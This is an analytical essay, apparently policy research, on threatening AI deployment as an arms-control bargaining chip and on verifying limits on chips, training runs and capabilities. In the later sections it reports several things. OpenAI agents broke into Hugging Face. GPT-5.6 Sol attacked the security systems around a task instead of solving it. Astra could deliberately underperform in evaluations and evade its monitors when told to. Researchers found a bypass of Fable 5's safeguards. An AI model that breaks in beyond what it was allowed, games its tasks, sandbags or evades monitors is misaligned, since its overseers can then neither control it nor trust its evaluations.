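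The tactic was already familiar enough for the political scientists Bresler and Gray (1977) to devote an article to it, *The bargaining chip and SALT*. A former participant in the talks wrote in *The bargaining chip theory*, a 1982 opinion article in The Christian Science Monitor, that supporters had described almost every strategic weapon of the SALT years as a bargaining chip at some point, and that the United States had deployed all of them in quantity except missile defences.

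Kissinger supported the long-range cruise missile in 1973 partly as a bargaining chip, but the armed forces found uses for it and became unwilling to give it up. By the time of the article, the United States planned to buy more than 8,500.

A government that wants its threat to deploy a weapon taken seriously has to fund the programme, sign contracts, train crews and include the weapon in its war plans. Each step gives more people a reason to defend the programme, including officers whose careers depend on it and members of Congress whose constituents build the weapon. Officials also have to tell Congress that the weapon is needed, which makes it awkward to say later that the country can do without it. If the other side starts building the same weapon, the programme's defenders gain a new military argument for keeping it.

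The MX, a large American missile with up to ten warheads, was called a bargaining chip, though the United States may not have intended to trade it. In 1983 a presidential commission recommended putting it in silos that Soviet missiles could destroy, partly because this might help win cuts in the Soviet SS-18 force. Woolf found no evidence that the Reagan administration planned to cancel the MX, and START did not require it to. The United States agreed to give up the missile only in START II, by which time the Pentagon had lost interest in it.

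Cooper sees START as a success for the tactic. He says the United States curtailed production of the MX and cancelled two mobile missiles because the treaty had closed the gap they were meant to fill. But the United States cancelled the mobile missiles in 1991 and 1992, as the Soviet Union was collapsing, so it would probably have needed them less even without the treaty.

Woolf's timeline also casts doubt on whether the buildup made the Soviets more willing to agree. American defence spending rose by 34 per cent between 1981 and 1986, but the START talks made no progress in that period. They took nine years, partly because negotiators had to decide how to limit and count the new American weapons. Cooper thinks spending is the wrong measure, since Soviet leaders may have cared more about the missiles arriving in Europe and about what SDI might achieve. He accepts that his evidence is circumstantial.

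The 1982 article recommended the opposite tactic, arguing that Congress could best push negotiators towards a ban on new land-based missiles with multiple warheads by refusing to pay for the MX. This might have made American officials more eager for a deal, but the Soviets would have had less reason to offer anything for a missile that Congress was about to cancel.

### How often coercive threats succeed

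Political scientists have also counted how often threats work. Sechser (2011) introduced the main dataset in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*. It contains 210 episodes, all after the armistice of November 1918. In each, one or more governments threatened to use military force unless another government made a material change, such as giving up territory.

Sechser left out threats between countries already at war, threats against rebels and other non-state groups, and cases with no explicit demand. He kept threats without a deadline. He also kept probable bluffs, because the target may not have recognized them as bluffs at the time. He counted a threat as a success only if the target fully complied with the main demands. By that standard, 87 of the 210 threats succeeded.

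| Type of threat | Number of threats | Full compliance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All threats | 210 | 41.4% |
| Challenger made a show of force | 162 | 50.0% |
| No show of force | 48 | 12.5% |
| Challenger spent more on its military than the target | 163 | 36.2% |
| Challenger did not spend more | 47 | 59.6% |
| Challenger had nuclear weapons and the target did not | 33 | 18.2% |
| Challenger had no such advantage | 177 | 45.8% |

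Threats seem to work better when governments back them with visible action, which supports the idea of costly signals. Public statements may matter less. Democratic leaders are supposed to lose more support among voters if they back down, yet threats by democracies succeeded 40 per cent of the time, slightly less often than threats by other governments. These simple comparisons don't account for other differences between the cases. *The Cost-Capitulation Paradox*, which uses more than 124,000 archival documents to catalogue American presidents' verbal threats and military mobilisations since 1970, casts doubt on theories about both public commitments and costly preparations.

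*Standoffs* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2017) used the same dataset to test whether nuclear weapons help a country's threats succeed. Its definition of success was stricter, because the challenger also had to get its way without using force. Nuclear-armed challengers succeeded 20 per cent of the time and others 32 per cent, but the difference was not statistically significant after adjusting for military power, the stakes and other factors. Sechser and Fuhrmann's explanation resembles Schelling's criticism of massive retaliation. They argue that a nuclear attack would harm the challenger's own interests too much for the threat to be believable in a limited dispute.

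### Threats that never had to be made

Low success rates for threats don't necessarily mean that power is useless, because some targets give in before anyone threatens them. Suppose a strong country and a weak country each have 100 disputes. Sixty targets give in to the strong country before it makes a threat, so it threatens only the 40 most stubborn, and 8 of them comply. Ten give in early to the weak country, which threatens the other 90, and 29 comply. A researcher who counts only explicit threats will record success rates of 20 per cent for the strong country and 32 per cent for the weak one, although the strong country got its way in 68 disputes and the weak one in 39.

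Sechser and Fuhrmann checked whether their results were distorted because nuclear powers made threats only in the hardest disputes. They found that 51 per cent of nuclear powers' demands concerned territory or leadership, which they classed as high stakes, compared with 72 per cent for other challengers. If nuclear powers had saved their threats for the hardest disputes, their share should have been higher. Sechser and Fuhrmann also used a statistical model that estimated both whether a country would make a threat and whether the threat would succeed, and their findings hardly changed. These tests make a large hidden advantage less likely but can't rule it out, partly because a broad category such as "territory" doesn't show how determined a particular target was.

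Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, object that most threats by nuclear-armed countries have nothing to do with nuclear weapons. They found only ten cases since 1945 in which a government demanded a change and threatened, openly or tacitly, to use nuclear weapons. They judge that about 30 per cent succeeded, the plausible successes being the American threat to Japan in 1945, the Cuban missile crisis and a Soviet threat to China in 1969.

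Their theory also explains why a threat's success can be hard to predict from the balance of power. A target that expects a nuclear threat and stays in the dispute anyway has already allowed for the other side's weapons and is probably very determined. The outcome then depends on what each side learns about the other during the crisis. An unexpected threat can have a larger effect, because the target has to reconsider a decision it made without considering the weapon. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which a deployment threat helped most when the follower had not expected deployment. With only ten cases, though, reclassifying one would change the success rate by about 10 percentage points.

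Selection can also make threats look more effective than they are. Governments may avoid threatening targets they expect to refuse, or may demand something the target was already prepared to give up. Lebow and Stein (1990) raised a related problem with deterrence studies, in which researchers have to infer whether a country that did not attack had ever intended to. Sechser thinks this is less of a problem for compellent threats, since a government is unlikely to demand something its target already plans to hand over. That is less certain in arms control, since the Soviets may have wanted limits on missile defence for their own reasons, and Japan needed relief from naval spending whether or not the Americans finished their battleships.

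Very little of this evidence concerns limits on weapons. Sechser sorts demands into territory, policy, reparations, leadership and "other", and counts demands to accept weapons inspectors as policy. Only a few of the failed threats by nuclear powers that Sechser and Fuhrmann list involve military equipment, installations or inspections. They include Israel's 1981 demand that Syria remove anti-aircraft missiles and the American and British demands in 1998 that Iraq readmit weapons inspectors. Most of the rest concern troops, rebels, hostages or wanted people.

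Even those few cases involved threats to use force. A threat to build or station a weapon does not meet Sechser's definition, so his dataset would exclude NATO's 1979 decision and all six cases above. The 41.4 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to how often a conditional deployment threat would succeed, and nobody has assembled a comparable count of such threats.

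## How deploying software differs from deploying missiles

In 1979 NATO threatened to station a specific number of missiles in Europe, starting in a specific year. The American government owned the missiles and made no money from them, and soldiers could cut them up once the Soviet Union had agreed to terms. An AI system differs from those missiles in all these respects. Some of the differences make country A's threat to deploy its model more believable, while others affect its promise not to deploy it.

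| Property of AI systems | Effect on A's threat | Effect on A's promise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A developer can switch hosted access off and on | Weaker before the deadline, but still usable afterwards | Weaker, since access can return in a day |
| Nobody can recall published weights | Weaker against a rival that could use them | Weaker, since nobody can undo a breach |
| Companies own the systems | Weaker, since a government needs a company to deploy | Weaker unless the government can bind every company |
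| Releases are gradual | Weaker, since there is no clear deadline | Stronger if B can test it in steps |
| Proof of a capability helps rivals | Stronger at first, then weaker | Little effect |
| Sales bring in revenue | Stronger | Weaker |
| The system may harm its owner | Weaker | Stronger |
| Copies and knowledge remain | Stronger, until rivals catch up | Weaker |

### Switching access off and publishing weights

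Most leading American models are hosted, meaning that developers sell access but keep the weights. Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that access to these models crosses borders but the models themselves stay in the United States. The developer can therefore end the deployment at any time. Reddie adds that once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can in practice contain their spread.

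Because A can withdraw a hosted model, B has less reason to give in before the deadline. In the running example, B gets 10 points if it refuses limits and A does nothing, and 7 if it signs and A keeps its promise. Suppose that A will withdraw the model whenever B signs, and that B loses 1 point for each month of deployment. If B refuses and A deploys on 1 June, B can sign a month later and still get 6 points. B should therefore sign before the deadline only if it is more than 75 per cent sure that A will deploy, compared with 50 per cent when deployment was permanent.

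The Soviet Union waited in much this way until 1983, and a deal was still possible afterwards. B would lose more by waiting if A used its model to speed up research, because A would keep the results after switching the model off.

If A threatens to publish a model's weights, B can't wait to see what happens before responding. But publication would let a rival with enough chips run the model too, so the threat would mainly worry a country that feared what criminals or third countries might do with it. After publishing the weights, A would also have nothing left to withdraw in exchange for B's signature.

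### Washington's suspension of two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026, the AI company Anthropic received a US government order to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including the company's own employees.

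Anthropic had released the models three days earlier. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was on general sale, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off all users because it had no reliable way to check their nationality in real time.

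The government acted after researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic thought the finding was minor but trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 went back on sale the next day.

This was not a bargaining threat against another country. Anthropic's statements mention no demand on a foreign government. The company made commitments of its own, promising American agencies earlier access to new models, faster reports of misuse and computing power for joint research.

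Washington could have made the suspension conditional by telling Beijing that the two models would stay off for as long as Chinese developers held back their own strongest systems. It probably had the legal means. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* concludes that the order most likely rested on a 2018 export control law, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence. The department had often sent such notices about chips bound for China, but never one this broad.

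However, a private letter would be a poor basis for a promise to a rival, because the rival couldn't read it and the department could withdraw it as quickly as it had written it.

The order also did not stop Americans, including Anthropic's own researchers, from using the models. A rival afraid of falling behind would care more about that use than about whether foreign customers could subscribe. It would also have little to fear from a threat to restore foreigners' access, and the restored access might even benefit its own companies.

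Access may therefore work better as part of a conditional offer. American companies already grant access selectively to foreign governments. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO's communications agency, the EU's cybersecurity agency and a Ukrainian ministry among the users of its cybersecurity tools. A rival that accepted limits could receive similar access, although it might worry about depending on a service that Washington can quickly cut off.

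### Companies own the systems

McNamara (2024) observes in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* that governments closely guard nuclear weapons, but private companies lead the development of AI. A president who threatens to deploy a model needs a company that will deploy it, or a copy that the government can run itself. The June order is evidence that Washington can stop a release, but not that it could force a company to release a model its engineers think is unsafe.

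To keep a promise, the president has to restrain every company that could break it. The June order covered only Anthropic. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House had also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few partners the government approved. OpenAI said it did not believe this kind of process should become "the long-term default".

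If A has four leading companies and B thinks each is 95 per cent likely to comply, the chance that all four will comply is only about 81 per cent, assuming they decide independently. If B also thinks A is 60 per cent likely to carry out its threat, B would need to be 88 per cent sure that A will keep its promise before signing, so 81 per cent isn't enough. A law that covered all developers would give B more confidence than four separate letters.

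### Astra's gradual release

The Soviet Union knew from NATO's missile deployment timetable when it had to decide. AI companies tend to release their strongest models in stages, so it can be hard to say when deployment begins.

In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level.

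On 3 September OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations, with paying customers to follow within days. It kept the most advanced cybersecurity functions for a small group of testers and planned to extend them later to other defenders through a programme, Daybreak Blue. In November it introduced a more specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, for a limited number of customers in another programme, Daybreak Red.

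OpenAI was not bargaining with anyone either. It said the restrictions were meant to prevent misuse and to stop the model from acting without authorisation, and it asked nothing of any foreign government.

If A had threatened to "deploy" Astra on a certain date, B could have argued about which of these steps counted. A country worried about cyberattacks might have objected to the first use by A's intelligence services, which might have come months before any customer had access, while one worried about its software industry would have objected to the general release. Few of the steps alone would have seemed important enough to justify accepting inspectors, so A would have had to name one in its threat.

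Releasing software in stages also gives negotiators more to trade. Washington could have offered to keep Astra's strongest cyber functions within the test group while a rival did the same with its own model, and the two could have reviewed the arrangement every few months. The rival could then have tested Washington's promise in small steps before relying on it for something larger. But outsiders can't count the testers, and OpenAI would have had to wait on diplomacy, as well as its own safety tests, before giving the tool to more defenders.

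Washington would have found it harder to use a wider release as a threat. If OpenAI had opened the functions to everyone, the rival's hackers could have used them against American targets. Giving the functions only to the American military would have frightened the rival more, but the rival could not have learned from OpenAI's announced stages whether the military had them.

### Proving what a model can do

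Soviet engineers already knew how to build missiles, so NATO lost little by letting them see that the Pershing II worked. An AI developer that proves its model has a new capability also shows its rivals that the capability is possible.

OpenAI gave some evidence of Astra's abilities without explaining how it had built the model. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI also tested it on 20 more recent flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. In another test, it broke out of a well-protected web browser and took control of the computer running it.

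These are a company's tests of its own product, so B might discount them. B could more easily trust the owners of the software, who can check whether a flaw is real. *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, an article by The Vanguard USA, relays OpenAI's claim that the newer model found at least 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, which the developers have since fixed. Each fix supports the claim, but it also removes a flaw that A could have exploited against B. Proving its cyber threat this way therefore weakens A's threat slightly.

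The proof also helps B copy the model. B's engineers learn what to aim for, and its government can fund the work with less fear that it is impossible. If A sells access to the model, B's engineers can also train their own model on its answers, a technique called distillation. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic guards against this by having Fable 5 automatically pass certain distillation requests to a less capable model.

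A demonstration therefore strengthens A's threat most in the first few months, before B has had time to copy what it saw. It does little to make A's promise more credible, because proof that a model is powerful is not evidence of whether A will keep it switched off.

### Revenue

NATO's members had to pay to maintain their missiles for as long as they kept them, whereas an AI company earns money from a model once it is deployed. OpenAI charges $10 for every million tokens (fragments of words) that a customer sends to Astra and $50 for every million the model produces (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6 Astra*). When the government suspended Fable 5, Anthropic objected that a narrow flaw should not be cause for "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

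B will therefore readily believe that A's companies mean to release their models and will doubt that they can delay release for long. Like the data centre in the earlier example, revenue makes deployment more attractive to A whether or not B has signed.

An agreement that let A sell a restricted version would reduce this problem. Suppose keeping an agreement that bans all deployment is worth 8 points to A. Breaking it is worth 7 without sales and 9 with them, so A will cheat. If A could legally earn 1.5 of the 2 points from sales by selling a version without the most dangerous functions, keeping the agreement would be worth 9.5 and A would do better to comply.

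Fable 5 and Astra are examples of such a compromise, though their developers adopted it for safety. But A would still have the full model, and its own staff could use it to speed up research. B might accept such terms if it mainly feared cyberattacks by A's customers, but not if it feared that A's researchers would pull further ahead.

### Harm to the owner

OpenAI lists two ways in which a model like Astra could cause serious harm: malicious people might misuse it, or the model might take harmful actions that nobody had authorised. The second could happen during development, before any customer has access, whereas a Pershing II missile could not leave its base by itself. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen its controls.

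The danger to A makes its threat to deploy harder to believe, as in the earlier calculation of the risk of catastrophe, but it also makes A's promise not to deploy easier to believe. B doesn't have to rely on A's goodwill if A is afraid of its own model.

Progress on safety reverses both effects. OpenAI tested whether its models would attack the security systems around a difficult task instead of solving it. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56 per cent of the tests when it had no production safeguards. Astra tried it in none. If such results convince A's leaders that the model is safe, they will be more willing to deploy it, and B should find the threat more credible and the promise less credible.

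Other results might keep A cautious. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers told Astra to evade the company's monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI found these problems mostly by instructing the model to misbehave, so they don't show that it would misbehave unprompted. But they give B a reason to think A's own engineers are still unsure.

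### What remains after a withdrawal

If A switches off its model, A still has the weights, probably in several copies. B could watch A delete one copy but couldn't be sure it was the last. A's engineers would also still know how to build another model. The Baruch Plan had the same weakness, since the Americans would still have known how to make bombs.

This weakens A's promise but leaves A able to resume if B cheats. But the threat becomes less effective as other developers reach the same level. McNamara expects much of AI to be expensive to develop at first and then relatively easy to replicate or adapt.

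A threat to release a capability that B's own companies already sell would achieve nothing, and the Fable 5 episode provides a small example. In one case described in the Amazon report, the model had written code to show how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, and all of them succeeded, including Anthropic's less capable Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. However, Anthropic had an interest in playing down the finding, and the test did not cover Mythos 5's strongest abilities.

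Holding back also becomes less attractive to A as copies spread. The Vanguard USA reports that some security researchers already complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put defenders at a disadvantage against attackers who remove the safeguards from models with published weights.

### The case for hardware as a visible threat

In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, an opinion article published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Muhammad Amir argues that nuclear arms control is a good model for rules on AI but not for enforcing them. Amir writes that a warhead programme needs rare materials and visible facilities, whereas the data, algorithms, computing power and skilled people behind AI are spread across the world economy.

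But computing power is easier to see, because developers train leading models on thousands of chips in large data centres. A rival can follow their construction by satellite, much as Soviet intelligence followed work on NATO's missile bases. Running a model for millions of customers, or running thousands of copies to do research, also takes many chips. B can therefore estimate the largest deployment A could manage, even if it doesn't know how capable the model is.

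Visible hardware helps most when A threatens to keep building. A can announce a new data centre, give a completion date and let B watch the progress, which makes the threat more like NATO's. Visible hardware helps much less when A threatens to release a model it has already trained, because the same chips can run an old model or a new one, and a data centre looks much the same from above before and after a release. If A published the weights, other people would run the model on their own chips.

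A could also make its promise more believable by giving up some of its chips as well as switching off the model. Inspectors would still need a way to tell what the remaining chips were doing. But if A had shipped a third of its chips to a neutral country, getting them back would take far longer than the one day Anthropic took to put Fable 5 back on sale.

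## What can be verified about chips, training and capabilities

Inspectors could start counting country B's chips soon after B signed an agreement. Finding out what B was using them for would be harder, and nobody yet has a reliable way to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Country A needs such checks because it has promised to hold back only if B complies.

### Why proof of compliance gives away secrets

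States usually compete in military technology without agreeing to limit it, as Scharre and Lamberth (2022) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman attribute this to the access inspectors need. A country that opens its bases enough to prove its compliance may also show a rival where to strike in a later war.

Daley (2026) applies their argument to AI in *Proving the Negative*. He says the problem is worst when a rival can't learn enough from outside and has to enter buildings where permitted and forbidden work go on side by side.

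Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, ask how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply the civilian economy has absorbed it. Missile silos are easy to monitor on both counts because they are large, stay in one place and have no commercial use. Biotechnology is difficult to monitor because the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may be full of trade secrets unrelated to weapons. The treaty banning biological weapons still has no standing inspection system, although Daley adds that negotiators also disagreed about export controls and research on defences.

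A large AI cluster is hard to hide, like a silo, because thousands of chips need a big building, cooling and a lot of electricity. But the same chips can serve paying customers, scientists, intelligence analysts and the armed forces, which makes the cluster more like the fermenter. To check that a training run stayed below a cap, an inspector might ask how many chips the operator has, how it connects them and how busy they are. The answers would also reveal how fast the country could mobilise its computing power and how a leading company organises its most valuable process.

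Five kinds of check could support an agreement. Those later in the table show more about what the chips are doing but are less ready to use.

| Check | What it can show | What it gives away | Readiness in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Production and sales records | How many chips exist and who first bought them | Customers and factory output | Usable now, but smuggling leaves large gaps |
| Declared inventories | Where a government says its chips are | The size and location of its computing capacity | Usable once governments agree |
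| Data centre inspection | Whether the declared chips are there | Layout, bottlenecks and perhaps military work | Usable with physical access |
| Records of training runs | What the chips have been doing | Methods, data and customers' requests, unless protected | Designs and early experiments |
| Hardware that attests to its own use | Which program a particular chip is running | Very little, if it works | Basic versions on sale, but probably not secure against a government |

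### Production and sales records

Only a few companies design AI chips, among them Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, and only a few factories can make the most advanced ones. Inspectors could count new chips at those factories before shipment. The chipmakers would have to disclose commercial information, but nothing about how their customers train models.

Existing chips are harder to count. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese buyers legally bought about 198,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before American export controls began in October 2022. It treats this as one of its least certain figures, because Nvidia sold the A100 worldwide and nobody knows exactly how many went to China. Later models that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market are easier to count.

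Smuggling is a larger source of error. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of the country's total computing power. If B declared only the chips in official sales records, it could leave a large part of its capacity out of the agreement.

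Buyers of smuggled chips have a reason to hide them as long as owning them is illegal. An agreement could remove that reason by letting owners keep any chip they declared, though this wouldn't help if B's government wanted a hidden reserve. Better records would make new smuggling harder. The think tank CNAS (2025) proposed that exporters notify the US government whenever a controlled chip crosses a border or changes owner, and that chip designers add software that lets an owner prove a chip is not in China.

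### Declared inventories and the search for hidden chips

Governments could exchange and check lists of their chips, as the superpowers did with missiles under the INF Treaty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a low-tech version that could begin immediately. Inspectors would visit each data centre, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed.

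A chip could also prove roughly where it is by exchanging signals with servers around the world. The time each reply takes limits how far away the chip can be. This would require no site visits and would disclose only a general location. But each chip would identify itself with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart think chips would need better protection against tampering first.

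A government's list of its chips covers only those it chooses to declare, so the other side has to look for undeclared ones. Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. They would find chips through mandatory reporting, intelligence work, monitoring of electricity use, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, in which one party demands to see a site it suspects. Once the chips were in monitored facilities, inspectors would first establish whether each group of chips was training new models or running existing ones.

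To enforce the draft's low limit, inspectors would have to search thoroughly enough to find clusters far smaller than those companies use for their leading models. An H100 can perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in a well-organised training run, so 1,000 of them would reach 10²⁴ operations in about a month.

The best-known estimate of how many chips a search could find comes from Plan A, the main scenario in *AI 2040*. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published the scenario in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the United States and China agree to control the chip supply together and to move existing chips into data centres that each could audit.

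Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who wrote some of the plan's text, reports that the group behind the plan thinks governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. It says most are in huge data centres that use as much electricity as power plants produce, and investigators could trace the rest through the records of companies such as Nvidia and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. In a summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox say that about 99 per cent of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare.

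The estimate assumes that both governments want the search to succeed, at least on the other's territory, and that chipmakers and third countries open their records. It also assumes that those records show where the chips are. If Epoch AI is right about smuggling, many Chinese chips have no reliable paper trail, so investigators would have to look for the buildings that house them and the electricity they use. The group is also unsure what hidden chips could do. Its *Additional research for Plan A* calls the modelling of covert projects a best guess on which team members had different intuitions.

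Whether accounting for 98.5 per cent of chips is enough depends on what the agreement is for. Epoch AI's median figures imply that China had the equivalent of about 2 million H100s at the end of 2025. The missing 1.5 per cent would be equivalent to 30,000 H100s, enough to reach the draft treaty's limit in about a day. In Plan A, however, monitored projects continue to advance, so a hidden project also has to keep up with them. The AI Futures Project calculates that a project with 1.5 per cent of a country's chips would take more than a decade to produce a decisive military advantage.

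Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* disputes how long that reassurance would last. The research group argues that chips and better software would accumulate during the years of restraint, and that a single secret project could eventually need no more than a week to reach superintelligence. A small error in the count would then matter much more than at the start.

### Inspecting data centres

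*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), compared satellite images of sites such as one in Memphis, Tennessee, with public documents and found that companies' announcements and permits did not always match what was on the ground. The images are therefore a useful independent check on a declaration, though analysts can't use them to count the chips inside a building.

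Inspectors inside a data centre can count its chips. They could also restrict training on those chips without seeing any of the operator's code. Chips that train a model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, whereas chips that answer customers' questions send out only text. Inspectors could therefore divide the data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could do this with minor changes to existing equipment. But developers are learning to train models with less communication, so inspectors would have to revise the speed limit between groups from time to time.

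Measuring electricity use would be less intrusive than a visit but also less reliable. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone would distinguish training from other work if a government was trying to disguise the training. They find that inspectors with more physical access can often do without advanced technology. But B's generals may prefer almost any device to foreign inspectors walking through a building that also does military work.

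### Records of training runs

Operators could record everything their chips do to show that too little time is left over for a forbidden training run. At the speed assumed above, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours (one chip working for one hour). A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm what the chips were doing for 95 per cent of that time, 360,000 chip-hours remain unexplained, about half of what the run would need.

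But two such data centres working together, or one over two months, would have enough. So inspectors have to add up unexplained time across sites and months, including sites too small to break the limit alone.

To confirm the register, inspectors could run some of the listed jobs again and compare the results. If one entry in 200 were false, repeating 600 jobs chosen at random would be enough to give a 95 per cent chance of including at least one false entry. However, inspectors would have to use machines that both countries trusted, which Scher and Thiergart call a tall order. A would want to be sure that the machines had not altered the results, and B would want to be sure that they had not copied its code.

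*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* has since proposed a way to avoid part of the problem, using equipment that operators could add to existing data centres and, in principle, build from standard components. Confidential data would stay inside the building, and inspectors would receive only information that both sides had agreed to disclose. According to the paper, the equipment could tie each use of a model to specific hardware and a specific time, distinguish training from ordinary use and check that only approved models were running. The design still needs critical review on paper before anyone tries to defeat it in a laboratory, and it depends on guards and inspectors to ensure that nobody has rewired the equipment.

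In a discussion of the proposal, one participant recommended starting with the checks on ordinary use and auditing finished models until checks on training are ready. A might then find out about a forbidden training run only after B had the model.

Monitoring equipment will also make mistakes. If it examines a million jobs a year and wrongly flags one in 100,000, it will raise ten false alarms a year even if nobody cheats. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* warns that an agreement would quickly collapse if one side treated every technical fault as a deliberate violation. The two sides would need to agree in advance on a procedure for disclosing more and more information until they could tell an accident from cheating.

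Cankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, describes the verification field as tiny and short of talent and money. Cankaya also stresses that monitoring devices must not give foreign hackers a new way in. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that the AI Futures Project's own assessment rates core work on inspection and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. Astral Codex Ten says the technology would take one to two years to prepare. Friedman thinks the AI 2040 scenario moves too fast from immature prototypes to monitoring almost all the world's AI chips.

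### Hardware that attests to its own use

*Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* explains that some Nvidia chips can already prove to an outsider that they are genuine and have the latest security updates. A related feature, confidential computing, creates a sealed area inside the chip and lets outsiders verify which code is running there. Companies use these features to protect their data from cloud providers and hackers.

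A government that physically possesses the chip is a more dangerous opponent, and Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by one. B might also distrust proof that depends on keys an American company put in the chip, since the company could help Washington forge that proof.

One response is to put each chip in a sealed case with a second processor that both sides have examined. The second processor would compare the chip's memory with the declared job and report whether they matched, without revealing the contents. Opening the case would destroy the chip. Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) still counted hardware changes among the least ready parts of its plan for a pause.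 The same devices could in principle also block forbidden jobs.

Rodriguez and Cox put the cost of the first verification hardware for Plan A at a few billion dollars and say later equipment would add between 0.1 and 1 per cent to the price of a new data centre. That is little compared with what companies spend on chips, so the main obstacles are time and mutual suspicion.

### Why a limit on compute is not a limit on capability

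All these checks measure chips and computation, so a cap still weakens as training methods improve. Suppose that each year, better methods let a developer match the previous year's model with a third of the computation. After three years, a training run at the 10²⁴ limit would produce a model as capable as one that would take 27 times as much computation to train today.

Negotiators could lower the limit to hold capability steady, but that would make verification harder. After three years, the limit would have to be about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP. Around 36 H100s could complete a run of that size in a month, compared with about 1,000 for the original limit. Astral Codex Ten's account of Plan A accepts that once a dangerous system needs only the equipment of a university laboratory, rivals who distrust each other can't make a verifiable deal.

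Researchers disagree about how soon that might happen. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic argued that if scientists could still publish freely, they would probably find an algorithm powerful enough to make large data centres unnecessary. Another reader replied that about 90 per cent of progress in algorithms depends on a lot of computing power, in which case a cap would slow that progress too. Defenders of the plan also pointed out that it includes measures to slow research on algorithms.

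Developers can also make a finished model more capable by letting it do more computation during use, for example by working on a problem for hours or comparing many attempts. Daley notes that this can add abilities without another training run, so B could comply with a training cap and still make its AI more capable. An agreement could limit how much computing power each side devotes to running its strongest models, but inspectors would then have to monitor all use of those models, including any copies.

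To verify a direct limit on capabilities, inspectors would have to know that they were testing the model B actually used, that the test would not leak the model, and that the test measured the right thing. Confidential computing may help with the first two. The third is harder because testers can show that a model is able to break into a network, but they can't infer from a failed attempt that it is unable to. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform without detection when told to, which makes a failed attempt even weaker evidence that a model lacks the capability.

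Al Ramiah and colleagues would use tests to adjust the compute limit. When a new model matched an older one with less computation, a panel would lower the limit accordingly. B would always have a clear number to obey, but might object that A's experts could keep changing it.

### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Their instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so they needed inspections to settle doubtful cases. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed later that year allowed underground tests to continue.

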